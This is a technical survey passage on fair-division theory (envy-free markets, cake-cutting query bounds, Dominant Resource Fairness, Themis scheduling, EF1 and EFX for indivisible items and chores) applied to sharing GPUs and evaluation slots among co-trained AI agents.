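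*Approximating Competitive Equilibrium by Nash Welfare* (2024) points out that maximising the product of the agents' values can cause envy without homogeneity. Suppose two agents share one resource, and the first values its share at the amount received raised to the power 1/2, the second at the amount raised to the power 3/4. Maximising the product gives them 40% and 60%, so the first envies the second, while an equal-budget market gives each of them half. Training often has such diminishing returns. A developer can avoid the problem in this example by using training speed instead of accuracy as the value, because speed doubles when compute doubles and ranks the shares in the same order as accuracy does.

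Outside the homogeneous case, the market can have several equilibria that suit different agents, so the developer has to choose among them. Finding even one equilibrium can be computationally hard when an agent's value is a sum of separate curves with diminishing returns.

### Dworkin's auction

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin arrived at equal budgets by asking what an equal share of resources is. In his thought experiment, shipwreck survivors on an uninhabited island receive equal numbers of clamshells and use them to bid for everything there. Pomona College's *Dworkin Notes for September 24* explain that he uses an auction because each person's share should reflect what other people lose by going without it. The division passes Dworkin's "envy test" if nobody would trade their bundle for anyone else's.

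Heath (2004), in *Dworkin's auction*, objects that auctions have no conceptual connection with envy-freeness and that the argument needs highly idealised conditions. The objection is right about auctions in general. If a developer sold GPU hours one lot at a time, an agent might spend all its tokens on the first lot, and another agent might then buy better hours for almost nothing. In Dworkin's version, the auctioneer keeps adjusting prices until everything sells and nobody wants to change a bid. That condition and the equal budgets together rule out envy.

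*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) suggests an auction of this kind for AI agents that act for human users. Each user would receive the same amount of a virtual currency, which their agent would use to bid for computing power, proprietary datasets, priority slots for tasks and specialised tools. Issuing new credits at intervals would let the division follow changes in what users want. The envy test would count any unspent currency as part of a user's bundle.

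Researchers at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto made this proposal, but they do not test it or specify how prices would form. It gives users equal budgets, so applying it to co-training would mean giving tokens to the agents instead.

Tomašev and colleagues warn that more capable agents may bid more effectively or get more out of the same resources. Only the bidding threatens envy-freeness, because envy depends on how an agent values each bundle for itself, not on what another agent achieves with its bundle. A skilled bargainer may get a better price than other agents. Similarly, one user of Gandiva_fair ended up envying another after making the same kind of trade at a worse rate. Posting one price for everybody reduces this risk, though an agent may still gain by misstating what it wants.

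### Machine time as a cake

A developer can easily post prices when a cluster has a few types of hardware. But the value of machine time can vary more finely, because an hour may be worth more to an agent when the network is quiet or just after another agent has produced new data. Mathematicians model this kind of resource as a cake, represented by the interval from 0 to 1. Each agent's valuation is additive, and a single instant has no value. Equal-budget prices also exist for a cake, but they depend on the agents' entire valuations, and a developer can ask the agents only a limited number of questions.

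The standard model, named after Jack Robertson and William Webb, allows two kinds of query. In an evaluation query, an agent reports how much it values a given interval. In a cut query, the agent is given a starting point and a value, and reports where the interval must end to have that value. The model assumes exact and truthful answers.

Two agents can use cut-and-choose. Suppose they share one GPU for 24 hours. Agent 1 values every hour equally, and agent 2 values each of the first 12 hours three times as much as each later one. If agent 1 cuts, it does so at hour 12, and agent 2 takes the first half, worth 75% of the total to agent 2. If agent 2 cuts, it does so at hour 8, and agent 1 takes the last 16 hours, worth 67% to agent 1. Neither agent envies the other in either case, but the cutter gets half by its own valuation while the other agent gets more. The developer might therefore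 choose the cutter at random.

John Selfridge and John Conway independently found a method for three agents:

1. Agent 1 cuts the cake into three parts that it values equally.
2. Agent 2 trims the part it likes best until it ties with its second favourite, and sets the trimmings aside.
3. Agent 3 picks a part, then agent 2, then agent 1. If agent 3 leaves the trimmed part, agent 2 must take it.
4. Of agents 2 and 3, the one without the trimmed part cuts the trimmings into three equal portions by its own valuation. The agent with the trimmed part picks a portion first, then agent 1, and the agent that cut the trimmings gets the last one.

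After step 3 there is no envy, because agent 3 picked first, agent 2 has one of its two tied favourites, and agent 1 has an untrimmed part. The trimmings must still be divided. Agent 1 would not envy the holder of the trimmed part even if that agent received all the trimmings, because the trimmed part and the trimmings together make up one of the three parts agent 1 cut. Agent 1 also does not envy the agent that cuts the trimmings, because agent 1 picks before that agent does.

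In the literature, agent 1 is said to dominate the holder of the trimmed part. In general, if $R'$ is the part of the cake not yet allocated, agent $i$ dominates agent $j$ when

$$v_i(A_i) - v_i(A_j) \ge v_i(R').$$

Protocols for more agents build an envy-free division of part of the cake until everyone outside some group dominates everyone inside it. The outsiders can then leave with what they have, and the group divides the rest by the same method. Each round involves fewer agents than the last, so the whole cake is eventually divided.

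### How many queries an exact division needs

An agent's advantage may be tiny, which makes it hard to secure. *Cutting Down the Tower* (Ye and Bai, 2026) uses a step in which an agent cuts the remaining cake into $n$ parts it values equally, and at least two of them are handed out at what that agent considers full value. What remains is then worth at most $(n-2)/n$ of its previous value to the agent that cut. With four agents, the value at least halves each time, so an advantage of one millionth takes about 20 steps to secure. But an advantage can be arbitrarily small, so no fixed number of steps is always enough.

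Steven Brams and Alan Taylor published the first envy-free protocol for any number of agents, $n$, in 1995. It always finishes, but the number of queries depends on the agents' valuations and can be arbitrarily large even for a fixed $n$. In 2009 Ariel Procaccia proved that every protocol needs at least on the order of $n^2$ queries. Haris Aziz and Simon Mackenzie found the first protocol with a limit that depends only on $n$ in 2016. Their protocol generates enough partial divisions to let agents exchange pieces without conflict. This takes an enormous number of divisions, and the limit on queries was $n^{n^{n^{n^{n^n}}}}$. Sokolov reduced the limit in 2023, but it remained extremely large.

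Progress was much faster in late 2026, when Ye and Bai found that a modest number of partial divisions is enough. If an agent barely prefers its own piece to another, their protocol adds a little cake to the other piece until the agent will accept it. If the preference is large, repeated steps shrink the remaining cake until the agent values it less than the difference between the two pieces. If only a few partial divisions can help a pair of agents, the protocol stops relying on those divisions and handles that pair in another way. Each remaining need can then have its own partial division. The protocol still took exponentially many queries because its routine for trimming pieces was slow.

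In October, *Exact Envy-Free Cake Cutting with Polynomial Expected Queries* (Mackenzie and Suzuki, 2026) replaced the slow routines with randomised ones that compensate agents with small amounts of cake. Chance affects only how long the protocol takes, and every division it returns is exactly envy-free. In November, *The Query Complexity of Envy-Free Division* (Farhadi and Hajiaghayi, 2026) reduced the average number of queries and proved that randomisation cannot bring it below the order of $n^2$.

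*A Deterministic Polynomial-Query Protocol for Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (Aziz, 2026) then removed the need for randomness. The slow part had been finding which agent should hold which trimmed piece, among $n!$ possible assignments. The protocol keeps estimates for all the assignments in one shared table and tests their medians. Each failed test eliminates at least half of the remaining assignments, so about $n \log n$ rounds are enough. The main theorem, which the proof checker Lean verifies, limits the number of queries to order $n^7\log n$, and a refinement lowers this to $n^6\log n$.

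*Tight Deterministic Bounds for Exact Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (Ye, 2026) gives a deterministic protocol that uses on the order of $n^3$ queries and proves that no deterministic protocol can improve on this by more than a constant factor. The protocol permanently settles about $n^2$ comparisons between an agent and a bundle, using on the order of $n$ queries for each on average.

| Result | Date | Queries for $n$ agents |
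|---|---|---|
| Brams and Taylor | 1995 | finite, but no limit set by $n$ alone |
| Procaccia | 2009 | at least order $n^2$ |
| Aziz and Mackenzie | 2016 | $n^{n^{n^{n^{n^n}}}}$ |
| Sokolov | 2023 | roughly $n^{8n^2}$ |
| Ye and Bai | September 2026 | $2^n$ times a power of $n$ |
| Mackenzie and Suzuki, randomised | October 2026 | about $n^{30}$ on average |
| Farhadi and Hajiaghayi, randomised | November 2026 | order $n^{12}\log n$ on average |
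| Aziz | November 2026 | order $n^6\log n$ |
| Ye | November to December 2026 | order $n^3$, and no fewer |

AI wrote most of that last paper. According to Gasarch, its provenance statement names OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and the absence of a human author is deliberate. Eleven people, including Aziz, Mackenzie, Procaccia and Qilin Ye, appear as contributors, and they plan to publish a human-written version within a few months. The paper's page on Hexagon, the site that hosts it, is labeled "Primarily AI-generated text" and "Human understanding: some parts".

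For ten agents, $n^3$ is only 1,000, although the constant factor could make the actual number of queries much larger. If the agents are models in training, each query might require a profiling run, and the answer would be a noisy measurement instead of the exact value that the theorems assume. Exact envy-freeness may not be worth that many queries. The lower bound of order $n^3$ holds even when every agent values all parts of the cake almost equally, and in that case giving the agents intervals of equal length requires no queries and causes almost no envy.

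### Uninterrupted blocks

These protocols can give an agent many short intervals, and every interruption delays a training job. *Themis* reports that adding or removing GPUs took a median of about 35 seconds in its tests, and saving a model beforehand took another 5 to 10. One such delay matters little to a job that runs for hours, but hundreds would add up. A developer might therefore want to give each agent a single uninterrupted block.

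Mathematicians proved in 1980 that an envy-free division giving each agent a single block always exists. Finding one is much harder than finding a division into scattered pieces. With $n$ blocks there are only $n-1$ cuts and no scraps to compensate anyone with, so every cut has to be in exactly the right place. Walter Stromquist proved that for three or more agents, no protocol can always find such a division with finitely many queries, even if the number of queries may depend on the valuations.

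Allowing a small amount of envy makes the problem solvable. If every agent values the whole cake at 1, a division is $\varepsilon$-envy-free when no agent values another's block at more than $\varepsilon$ above its own. *Nearly Settling the Complexity of Connected ε-Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (Mackenzie and Suzuki, 2026) shows that the number of queries needed depends sharply on the number of agents. For three or four agents it grows like $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, so making $\varepsilon$ 1,000 times smaller adds only a fixed number of queries. For five agents it grows at most like $\log^2(1/\varepsilon)$. For seven or more it grows at least like $\varepsilon^{-1/3}$, so making $\varepsilon$ 1,000 times smaller makes this lower bound ten times larger. Nobody yet knows which pattern six agents follow.

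The proof for seven agents encodes a long path in their valuations. Any nearly envy-free division shows where the path ends, but each query shows only a small stretch of it. Finding such a division may be hard even when the valuations are fully known. With 13 or more agents, the problem is PPAD-complete, and no fast general method is known for PPAD-complete problems.

Mackenzie and Suzuki directed many copies of OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude, which developed the proofs and wrote most of the paper. Lean verifies the main results about queries.

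### Resources needed in fixed proportions

Some agents need several resources together, such as a certain amount of memory for each processor. Ali Ghodsi and colleagues proposed Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF) for this case in 2011. An agent's dominant resource is the one that each of its tasks uses most, measured as a fraction of the total supply. DRF gives every agent the same fraction of its dominant resource and makes that fraction as large as possible.

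Parkes, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness*, explain the rule with a system that has 9 CPUs and 18 GB of memory. Each of agent 1's tasks needs 1 CPU and 4 GB, or 1/9 of the CPUs and 2/9 of the memory, so memory is its dominant resource. Each of agent 2's tasks needs 3 CPUs and 1 GB, so its dominant resource is CPUs, of which a task uses a third. If the agents run $y$ and $z$ tasks, DRF requires

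$$\frac{2y}{9} = \frac{z}{3}, \qquad y + 3z \le 9, \qquad 4y + z \le 18.$$

The largest solution is $y=3$ and $z=2$. Agent 1 gets 3 CPUs and 12 GB, agent 2 gets 6 CPUs and 2 GB, and each has two thirds of its dominant resource. Under the identical split they would run only 2.25 and 1.5 tasks.

DRF is envy-free because no agent holds a larger fraction of any resource than the common fraction. So another agent's bundle never contains more of agent $i$'s dominant resource than agent $i$ already has, and agent $i$ cannot run more tasks without more of that resource. In the example, agent 1 could run only half a task with agent 2's bundle, and agent 2 could run only one task with agent 1's.

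An equal-budget market would instead maximise the product $yz$, giving about 4.09 tasks to agent 1 and 1.64 to agent 2. This division is also envy-free, and it uses all the memory, whereas DRF leaves 4 GB idle. DRF is still Pareto efficient, since the CPUs have run out and neither agent can run tasks with memory alone. Its main advantage over the market is that agents cannot gain by misreporting what they need.

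DRF can reduce total output. Parkes and colleagues measure each agent's utility as the fraction of its dominant resource that it can use. With $m$ resources, DRF can achieve as little as roughly $1/m$ of the highest possible total utility. They prove that any rule that is envy-free, gives the sharing incentive or is strategy-proof has the same weakness. DRF's guarantees also assume that agents can run fractions of a task, which is not always true when a model needs a whole machine.

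### When the position of a GPU matters

DRF counts GPUs but ignores where they are. *Themis*, a 2020 paper from the University of Wisconsin–Madison and Microsoft Research, gives an example with two image classifiers, VGG16 and Inceptionv3. VGG16 has many parameters, so it slows down when its GPUs exchange updates over the network, while Inceptionv3 is much less sensitive. The cluster has one machine with four GPUs and two machines with two each. DRF gives each job four GPUs, but it may give Inceptionv3 the four-GPU machine and VGG16 the other two machines. VGG16 then envies Inceptionv3, and swapping their shares would speed up VGG16 without slowing Inceptionv3 down.

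DRF also permits the opposite assignment, which would cause no envy, but it gives the scheduler no reason to prefer it, because each side gets four GPUs either way. New jobs could also wait a long time for a share, because DRF reassigns hardware as tasks finish, and the median task in the cluster that *Themis* analyses used 3.75 hours of GPU time.

Themis schedules what the paper calls apps, each of which is a training job or a group of related ones. It scores each app by

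$$\rho = \frac{\text{finishing time in the shared cluster}}{\text{finishing time alone with } 1/N \text{ of the cluster}},$$

where $N$ is the number of apps. An app has its sharing incentive if $\rho$ is at most 1. Apps hold GPUs on short leases, and when leases expire the scheduler holds an auction:

1. It offers the free GPUs to the apps with the highest $\rho$. In the tests, these were the worst-off fifth.
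2. Each app bids by reporting the $\rho$ it expects with different sets of GPUs. In the paper's example, an app sharing 16 GPUs with three others reports 2 for two GPUs, 1 for four and 0.5 for eight.
3. The scheduler finds the allocation that maximises the product of $1/\rho$ over the bidders, so it maximises a product of utilities.
4. It then holds back part of what each bidder won. The more an app's presence costs the other bidders, the more it gives up, which is meant to discourage exaggerated bids.
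5. Apps that did not bid receive the withheld GPUs at random.

*Themis* states that the auction is envy-free, but the proof has gaps. It assumes that doubling an app's GPUs halves its $\rho$, but $\rho$ also includes time that has already passed, which extra GPUs cannot shorten. It also relies on a theorem about divisible goods, while the apps bid for whole GPUs. Suppose two identical apps compete for three identical GPUs. The allocation with the highest product gives two GPUs to one app and one to the other, which causes envy. Under the paper's formula, each app keeps two thirds of a GPU after the holdback, so the envy disappears only if the scheduler can hand out fractions of a GPU. Even then, the guarantee does not cover apps left out of the auction.

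The experiments measured $\rho$ and efficiency but not envy. They used 64 K80 GPUs on 20 machines and jobs based on a Microsoft trace. Themis's highest $\rho$ was better than that of four other schedulers, by factors of 2.2 (Gandiva), 2.25 (Tiresias), 1.75 (Optimus) and 3.25 (SLAQ). On a workload with larger jobs, Themis was about 5% more efficient than Gandiva in total GPU time and about 250% more efficient than SLAQ. When jobs needed only one or two GPUs, all the schedulers were similarly efficient.

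Short jobs gained the most from Themis. One that needed about 83 minutes of GPU time had a $\rho$ of about 1.2 under Themis, compared with 1.9 under Tiresias, which equalises GPU time. The short job still missed its sharing incentive by about 20%. A job that needed about 580 minutes did slightly worse under Themis, with a $\rho$ of about 1 instead of 0.9. In simulations, random errors of up to 20% in the bids changed the highest $\rho$ by about 11%. This is encouraging for co-training, where estimates of progress are also likely to be rough.

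Later schedulers take more account of differences between types of GPU, but Gavel and Gandiva_fair, both published later in 2020, do not guarantee envy-freeness. Mo and colleagues' 2024 scheduler, OEF, comes closer to an equal-budget market, since the split they propose for speedups of 2, 3 and 4 is the one such a market would produce.

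## Splitting whole machines and evaluation slots

If two agents want the same machine and only one can have it, the agent without it will envy the other under any rule. With more items, an envy-free split sometimes exists, but it is hard to determine whether one does. *Fair Allocation of goods and chores*, a 2023 survey, notes that this problem is NP-complete even when each agent finds every item either useful or useless. Most research on indivisible items therefore allows some envy, provided that removing a single item would eliminate it.

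### EF1 and EFX

Write $A_j \setminus g$ for agent $j$'s bundle without item $g$. A split is EF1 if, for all agents $i$ and $j$ where $j$ has at least one item,

$$v_i(A_i) \ge v_i(A_j \setminus g) \quad \text{for some item } g \text{ in } A_j.$$

An allocation is EFX if the same inequality holds for every item $g$ in $A_j$. With additive valuations, EF1 requires an agent's envy to disappear when its favorite item is removed from the other bundle, while EFX requires this even when its least favorite is removed.

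*Fair Division of Indivisible Items* (Hsu, 2025) illustrates the difference between EF1 and EFX with two one-dollar coins and a five-dollar note. The same numbers could describe two slow machines worth 1 each and a fast one worth 5. Suppose agent 1 gets a slow machine and agent 2 gets the other two. Agent 1 values its own bundle at 1 and the other at 6. Removing the fast machine from agent 2's bundle leaves 1, so the split is EF1. Removing the slow one instead leaves 5, so the split is not EFX. An EFX split gives the fast machine to one agent and both slow ones to the other. The agent with the slow machines still envies the other, but its bundle is worth 2 instead of 1.

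### Taking turns

In round-robin picking, agents take turns in a fixed order, and each takes the remaining item it values most. If valuations are additive, the result is always EF1. An agent never envies one that picks after it, because it chooses first in every round. It may envy an agent that picks before it, but removing that agent's first pick ends the envy. This is because it values its own first pick at least as much as the other agent's second, which was still available when it chose, its own second pick at least as much as the other's third, and so on.

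*Fair Division of Indivisible Goods* (2022) explains that the order can change from round to round as long as the number of turns stays balanced. Round-robin uses only each agent's ranking of the items, and according to *Round-Robin Beyond Additive Agents* (2023), it still leads to EF1 splits in equilibrium when additive agents pick strategically.

Taking turns falls well short of EFX. *First In, Last Out* (Anholcer, Bartkowiak et al., 2026) studies agents that value their favourite of $m$ items at $m$, the next at $m-1$, and so on down to 1. With five or more agents, no order fixed in advance can guarantee EFX once there are more than two items per agent. Over $T$ rounds with $n$ agents, round-robin can leave envy that disappears only after removing about $\sqrt{2(n-1)T/n}$ of the least valuable items from the envied bundle. For ten agents and 50 rounds, that is nine or ten items out of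 50. Reversing the order every round lowers the figure to about nine, and for up to 20 agents and 90 rounds, no order of rounds beats reversal by more than one item.

Round-robin can fail to give even EF1 when valuations are not additive. Suppose there are three linked machines and three ordinary ones, and agent 1's model is too large for a single linked machine but trains well on two. Agent 1 values one linked machine at 0, two or three of them at 10, and each ordinary machine at 1. Agent 2 values each linked machine at 2 and each ordinary one at 1. Agent 1 picks the ordinary machines, because one linked machine alone is worthless to it, and agent 2 picks the linked ones. Agent 1 then values its own bundle at 3 and agent 2's at 10, even with one machine removed from agent 2's bundle.

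### The envy-cycle method

Richard Lipton and colleagues published a method in 2004 that avoids this problem:

1. Give any remaining item to an agent that nobody envies.
2. If somebody envies every agent, there must be a cycle of agents in which each envies the next. Give each agent in the cycle the next one's bundle, and repeat until there is an agent that nobody envies.
3. Continue until no items are left.

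Passing bundles around a cycle makes every agent in it better off and leaves the bundles unchanged. An item is added only to a bundle that nobody envies, so removing the newest item from a bundle ends any envy of it. The allocation is therefore EF1 for all monotone valuations, which are those where an extra item never lowers a bundle's value. The guarantee can fail if an item is a burden to some agents and useful to others.

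In the example with linked machines, the method can give agent 1 two linked machines and agent 2 the other four, which leaves no envy. The exchanges happen on paper before training starts, so no machine time is lost.

### Why EFX can be impossible

EFX was a more attractive goal. Ioannis Caragiannis, one of the researchers who proposed it in 2016, calls it "the property that we have that is closest to fairness" in Quanta Magazine's *With a Counterexample, Mathematicians Show That It’s an Unfair World* (2026). Two agents can always reach it by cut-and-choose, where one agent makes two bundles, either of which it would accept under EFX, and the other picks one.

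Akrami, Mackenzie and colleagues (2026) proved in *EFX Need Not Exist* that sometimes no EFX allocation exists for three agents and eight items. Their first counterexample ranked all 256 possible bundles for each agent. They found it with a SAT solver, a program that searches for ways to satisfy logical constraints. Mackenzie and Suzuki (2026) then found much simpler counterexamples in *Counterexamples to EFX for Submodular and Subadditive Valuations*, and the current version of *EFX Need Not Exist* gives a counterexample that readers can check by hand.

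The eight items are two each of types $A$, $B$ and $C$, plus single items $x$ and $y$. Agents $a$, $b$ and $c$ are each associated with one type. A single item is worth 1. A larger bundle is worth as much as the best pair in it, unless it contains an agent's special triple, in which case it is worth 7 to that agent.

| Value | To agent $a$ | To agent $b$ | To agent $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (special triple) | $BCx$ | $ACx$ | $ABx$ |
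| 6 | $Ay$ | $By$ | $Cy$ |
| 5 | $BC$ | $AC$ | $AB$ |
| 4 | $Ax$ | $Bx$ | $Cx$ |
| 3 | $By$, $Cy$ | $Ay$, $Cy$ | $Ay$, $By$ |
| 2 | $AB$, $AC$ | $AB$, $BC$ | $AC$, $BC$ |
| 1 | all other pairs | all other pairs | all other pairs |

Leave out the special triples for now. The pairs alone then allow only one EFX split, apart from versions that swap the agents along with their types:

1. Every agent needs at least two items. Otherwise another agent has four or more, and a pair worth at least 2 survives the removal of one of them.
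2. Say agent $a$ holds $y$. If its bundle has three or more items, it cannot include a $B$, because $By$ would survive a removal and agent $b$ values that pair at 6, more than it can get without $y$. The same goes for $C$. So the bundle takes at least two of the two $A$s and $x$. Agents $b$ and $c$ each need one of those three items to avoid envying $Ay$, and only one is left.
3. Agent $a$ therefore has just a pair. If it were $xy$, $By$ or $Cy$, a pair that agent $a$ prefers would always survive a removal from another bundle. So agent $a$ has exactly $Ay$.
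4. The items left are $A$, $B$, $B$, $C$, $C$ and $x$. Agent $b$ needs $Bx$ or $AC$, and agent $c$ needs $Cx$ or $AB$. With one $x$ and one $A$ between them, one agent must use the $x$ and the other the $A$. Say agent $b$ has $Bx$ and agent $c$ has $AB$.
5. If a $C$ joined $AB$, then removing the $B$ would leave $AC$, worth 5 to agent $b$, which has only 4. So agent $b$ gets both $C$s.

The resulting split gives $Ay$ to agent $a$, $BCCx$ to agent $b$ and $AB$ to agent $c$. Once the special triples are restored, removing one $C$ from agent $b$'s bundle leaves $BCx$, which agent $a$ values at 7, more than the 6 it assigns to its own bundle. This split, which was the only EFX one, is therefore no longer EFX.

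Raising the value of the triples doesn't make any other split EFX. A new EFX split would need an agent to hold its own special triple, since otherwise no agent values its own bundle more than before. Every special triple contains $x$, so only one agent can hold one. If agent $a$ has $BCx$, the other two need bundles worth at least 4 without using $x$. There are not enough $B$s and $C$s left for either of them to use $y$, so agent $b$ must have $AC$ and agent $c$ must have $AB$, each worth 5. Adding $y$ to any of the three bundles then breaks EFX, because the bundle still contains $By$ or $Cy$ after some other item is removed, and agent $b$ or agent $c$ values that pair at 6, more than the 5 it has.

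The smallest counterexample for three agents has eight items, because Akrami and colleagues also prove that an EFX split always exists with seven or fewer. The counterexample extends to any larger number of agents, $n$, if there are at least $n+5$ items.

### Evaluation slots that test overlapping skills

The values in the table look contrived, but EFX can also fail for a more natural kind of valuation called weighted coverage. Each item covers a set of features, each feature has a weight, and a bundle is worth the total weight of the features it covers:

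$$v(S) = \sum_{f \text{ covered by } S} w_f.$$

Covering a feature a second time adds no value. Suppose each evaluation slot runs a test suite, and the features are the skills the suite tests. An agent gives weight 3 to coding, 2 to planning and 1 to tool use. A slot that tests coding and planning is worth 5 to the agent, and one that tests planning and tool use is worth 3. Together they are worth 6 instead of 8, because planning counts only once.

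Such valuations are submodular, which means that an item never adds more value when the agent already has more items. Akrami and colleagues show that any counterexample with monotone valuations has a weighted-coverage version. They first add a tiny bonus for every item, so that adding an item always makes a bundle strictly better. They then define one feature for each incomplete bundle, covered by exactly the items outside that bundle, and choose weights that reproduce each agent's ranking. This takes many features, so actual test suites may rarely cause the problem, but diminishing returns alone cannot rule it out.

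### What remains possible for EFX

An EFX split always exists for three agents with additive valuations. Whether one always exists for four or more is an open question. One always exists for four additive agents if there are at most nine items, and for any number of additive agents if they have at most three different valuations between them. The second result might cover a large group of agents trained on only a few objectives.

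An EFX allocation exists for three agents if at least one has an additive valuation, and the other two can have any monotone valuations. *EFX Exists for Three Agents with One General Valuation* (Alkassar, Ashuri and colleagues, 2026) extends this result to any three agents of which two are compatible. Two agents are incompatible if some set of items can be split into two parts in two different ways, so that one agent prefers either part of the first split to either part of the second, while the other agent has the opposite preference.

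A developer can also settle for an approximation. A split is $\alpha$-EFX if every agent values its own bundle at no less than $\alpha$ times any other bundle with any one item removed. Many of these results start from a partial split and hand out the remaining items with the envy-cycle method. Suppose agent $i$ does not envy a bundle $T$, and a leftover item $g$ is worth at most a fraction $\beta$ of its own bundle. Then

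$$v_i(T \cup g) \le (1+\beta)\,v_i(A_i),$$

so adding $g$ to $T$ keeps the split at least $1/(1+\beta)$-EFX for that agent. If every leftover item is worth at most half of each agent's bundle, the guarantee is 2/3. The hard part is finding a partial split that leaves no item too valuable to hand out this way.

*Approximate Envy-Free Allocations up to any k Goods* (Filos-Ratsikas, Kalantzis and Wang, 2026) achieves 2/3 for up to eight additive agents when the comparison removes any one item, and 3/4 for any number of agents when it removes any two. *Complete 0.6477-EFX Allocations in Strongly Polynomial Time* (Prakash HV, 2026) raised the one-item guarantee for any number of additive agents from 0.618 to about 0.648. Its method sometimes lowers an agent's value or takes items back, which the ordinary envy-cycle method never does. GPT-6.2 Astra helped develop the proof, and Lean verifies that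 a split with this guarantee always exists.

| Valuations | Always possible | Sometimes impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Additive, up to 3 agents | EFX | – |
| Additive, 4 to 8 agents | 2/3-EFX | unknown |
| Additive, 9 or more agents | 0.648-EFX | unknown |
| Submodular, 3 or more agents | 1/2-EFX | anything above 0.958 |
| Subadditive, 3 or more agents | 1/2-EFX | anything above 0.891 |
| Monotone, 3 or more agents | no fixed fraction | any fixed fraction |

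A valuation is subadditive if two bundles together are never worth more than the sum of their separate values. For exactly three agents with such valuations, Akrami and colleagues raise the guarantee from 1/2 to 0.794, and only one of the three has to accept the approximation.

### Chores

Some items are chores, such as having to spend compute grading a co-trained agent's answers. A split of chores is EFX if removing any one chore from an agent's own bundle ends its envy. He and Tao (2026), in *EFX for Additive Chores*, proved that for any number of agents above three, an EFX split can be impossible even when costs are additive.

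Their example with four agents has three heavy chores, which each cost every agent 20. It also has ten light chores. Five of them cost 1 each for agents 1 and 2 and 7 each for agents 3 and 4, and the costs are reversed for the other five. No agent can take two heavy chores under EFX, so one agent, say agent 1, has none and the others have one each. All the agents must judge agent 1's bundle to cost at least 20. If one of the other three disagreed, it could hold only its heavy chore, and the remaining two could hold at most one light chore each. Agent 1 would then have at least eight light chores, which is more than EFX allows.

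For agent 1's bundle to cost every agent at least 20, it must contain at least three light chores of each kind. The bundle then costs agent 1 at least 24, or 23 after removing a chore that costs it 1, so EFX requires each other bundle to cost agent 1 at least 23. But the other bundles have only the three heavy chores, at most two light chores that cost it 7, and at most two that cost it 1. At least one of those bundles therefore costs agent 1 no more than 22, so no EFX split exists.

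### When limiting envy wastes resources

With additive valuations, EF1 and Pareto efficiency are always compatible. Caragiannis and colleagues proved that maximising the product of the agents' values, which gives the market outcome for divisible compute, achieves both for whole items as long as every agent can get something of value. Suppose agent $i$ envies agent $j$. Among the items in $j$'s bundle that $i$ values, let $g$ be the one with the lowest ratio $v_j(g)/v_i(g)$. Moving $g$ to agent $i$ cannot raise the product, and rearranging that condition gives

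$$v_i(A_i) + v_i(g) \;\ge\; v_j(A_j)\,\frac{v_i(g)}{v_j(g)} \;\ge\; v_i(A_j).$$

The second inequality holds because $g$ has the lowest ratio, which cannot exceed the ratio for the whole bundle. Removing $g$ therefore ends the envy. Splits that are both EF1 and efficient also always exist for chores with additive costs.

Diminishing returns can make the two conditions incompatible. *When One Good Is Not Enough* (Mackenzie and Suzuki, 2026) gives an example with two agents and eight items, three of one type and five of another. Only four splits satisfy EF1. Each gives both agents four items apiece, and each is worse for both agents than some uneven split. In one version, the agents value their shares at 3.50 and 3.83 under an EF1 split, and at 3.67 and 4.00 when one agent gets three items and the other gets five. The loss here is only about 4%, but with subadditive valuations, requiring EF1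 can make both agents miss gains of up to about 41%.

*Fair Division with Strictly Increasing Valuations* (Teh, 2026) shows that, with two agents, such a conflict requires at least eight items if every extra item adds some value. If some items can add no value, six are enough.

EFX can conflict with efficiency even when valuations are additive and every item is worth something to everyone. *Pareto Inefficiency of EFX* (Mahabadi, Ramakrishnan and Tarnawski, 2026) gives an example with four agents, two large items and six smaller ones. EFX requires each large item to be in a bundle of its own, so the two agents without one must share all the smaller items, including some that the agents with large items value more. In one such split, the agents' values are 7, 7, 8 and 6. A trade can raise the second agent's value to 8 without lowering anyone else's, but it breaks EFX by putting a small item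 in a bundle with a large one.

### What it costs to remove more envy

**Leaving items unassigned.** Ryoga Mahara proved that the developer can always find an EFX split for $n$ agents with any monotone valuations by leaving out at most $n-2$ items. In the counterexample above, leaving out one $C$ is enough. Agent $a$ gets $Ay$, agent $b$ gets $BCx$ and agent $c$ gets $AB$. The omitted machines are a small share of the total if there are many more machines than agents. With 20 agents and 200 machines, the developer would leave out at most 18 and could use them for something else. But this guarantees only EFX. If two agents want the same machine, one will envy the other unless neither gets it.

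**Side payments.** Payments can remove envy completely. Suppose agent 1 values the only machine at 10 and agent 2 values it at 6. If agent 1 takes it and pays agent 2 an amount $p$, neither envies the other when

$$10 - p \ge p \quad \text{and} \quad p \ge 6 - p,$$

so any payment from 3 to 5 works. If agent 2 had the machine, no payment would work, because agent 2 would pay at most 3 and agent 1 would need at least 5. In general, as Halpern and Shah proved, payments can remove envy exactly when no reshuffling of the same bundles among the agents would raise their total value.

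Bredereck, Deltl and colleagues (2026), in *Envy-free Allocations with Individual Payments*, study agents with limited budgets. With additive valuations, a solution always exists and is quick to find if each agent can pay a fraction $1-1/n$ of its value for its favourite item, which means budgets of 5 and 3 in the example. With smaller budgets there may be no solution, and deciding whether one exists is NP-hard.

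These results assume that a payment adds the same amount to an agent's utility whatever else the agent has. Money between AI agents would therefore have to be divisible, transferable and worth a steady amount to each of them. Hours on a shared pool of GPUs come closest. If the machine is worth 10 pool hours to agent 1 and 6 to agent 2, agent 1 could take it and give agent 2 four hours. Measuring values in pool hours also gives the agents a common unit. This fails if agent 1 has no hours to give, or if each extra hour is worth less than the last. Credits for later training could also work, but only if agents value later training. Reward is a poor substitute because it is also the training signal. Under GRPO, for example, a flat bonus on every attempt cancels out when the algorithm subtracts the group average.

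Tossing a coin for the machine gives both agents the same expected value, so neither envies the other before the toss, but one still goes without afterwards. Hosseini and colleagues describe research on lotteries that are envy-free before the draw and approximately so after it, and extend it to lotteries that are envy-free at one stage and give equal value at the other. A lottery requires no extra hardware, but a developer who trains each agent only once may care more about the outcome than the odds. For many items, separate draws are also worse than taking turns. If two agents toss a coin for each of 100 identical evaluation slots, a typical result is about 55 to 45, whereas alternating gives each exactly 50.

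Rotating a machine between agents divides it by time, so two agents can each have it for half of every day. This is especially useful when each agent's model needs two GPUs at once, because each agent can use the pair half the time. However, every handover interrupts training. At 45 seconds each, roughly the delay that *Themis* measured, daily handovers waste about 0.05% of the machine's time, but handovers every ten minutes waste 7.5%.

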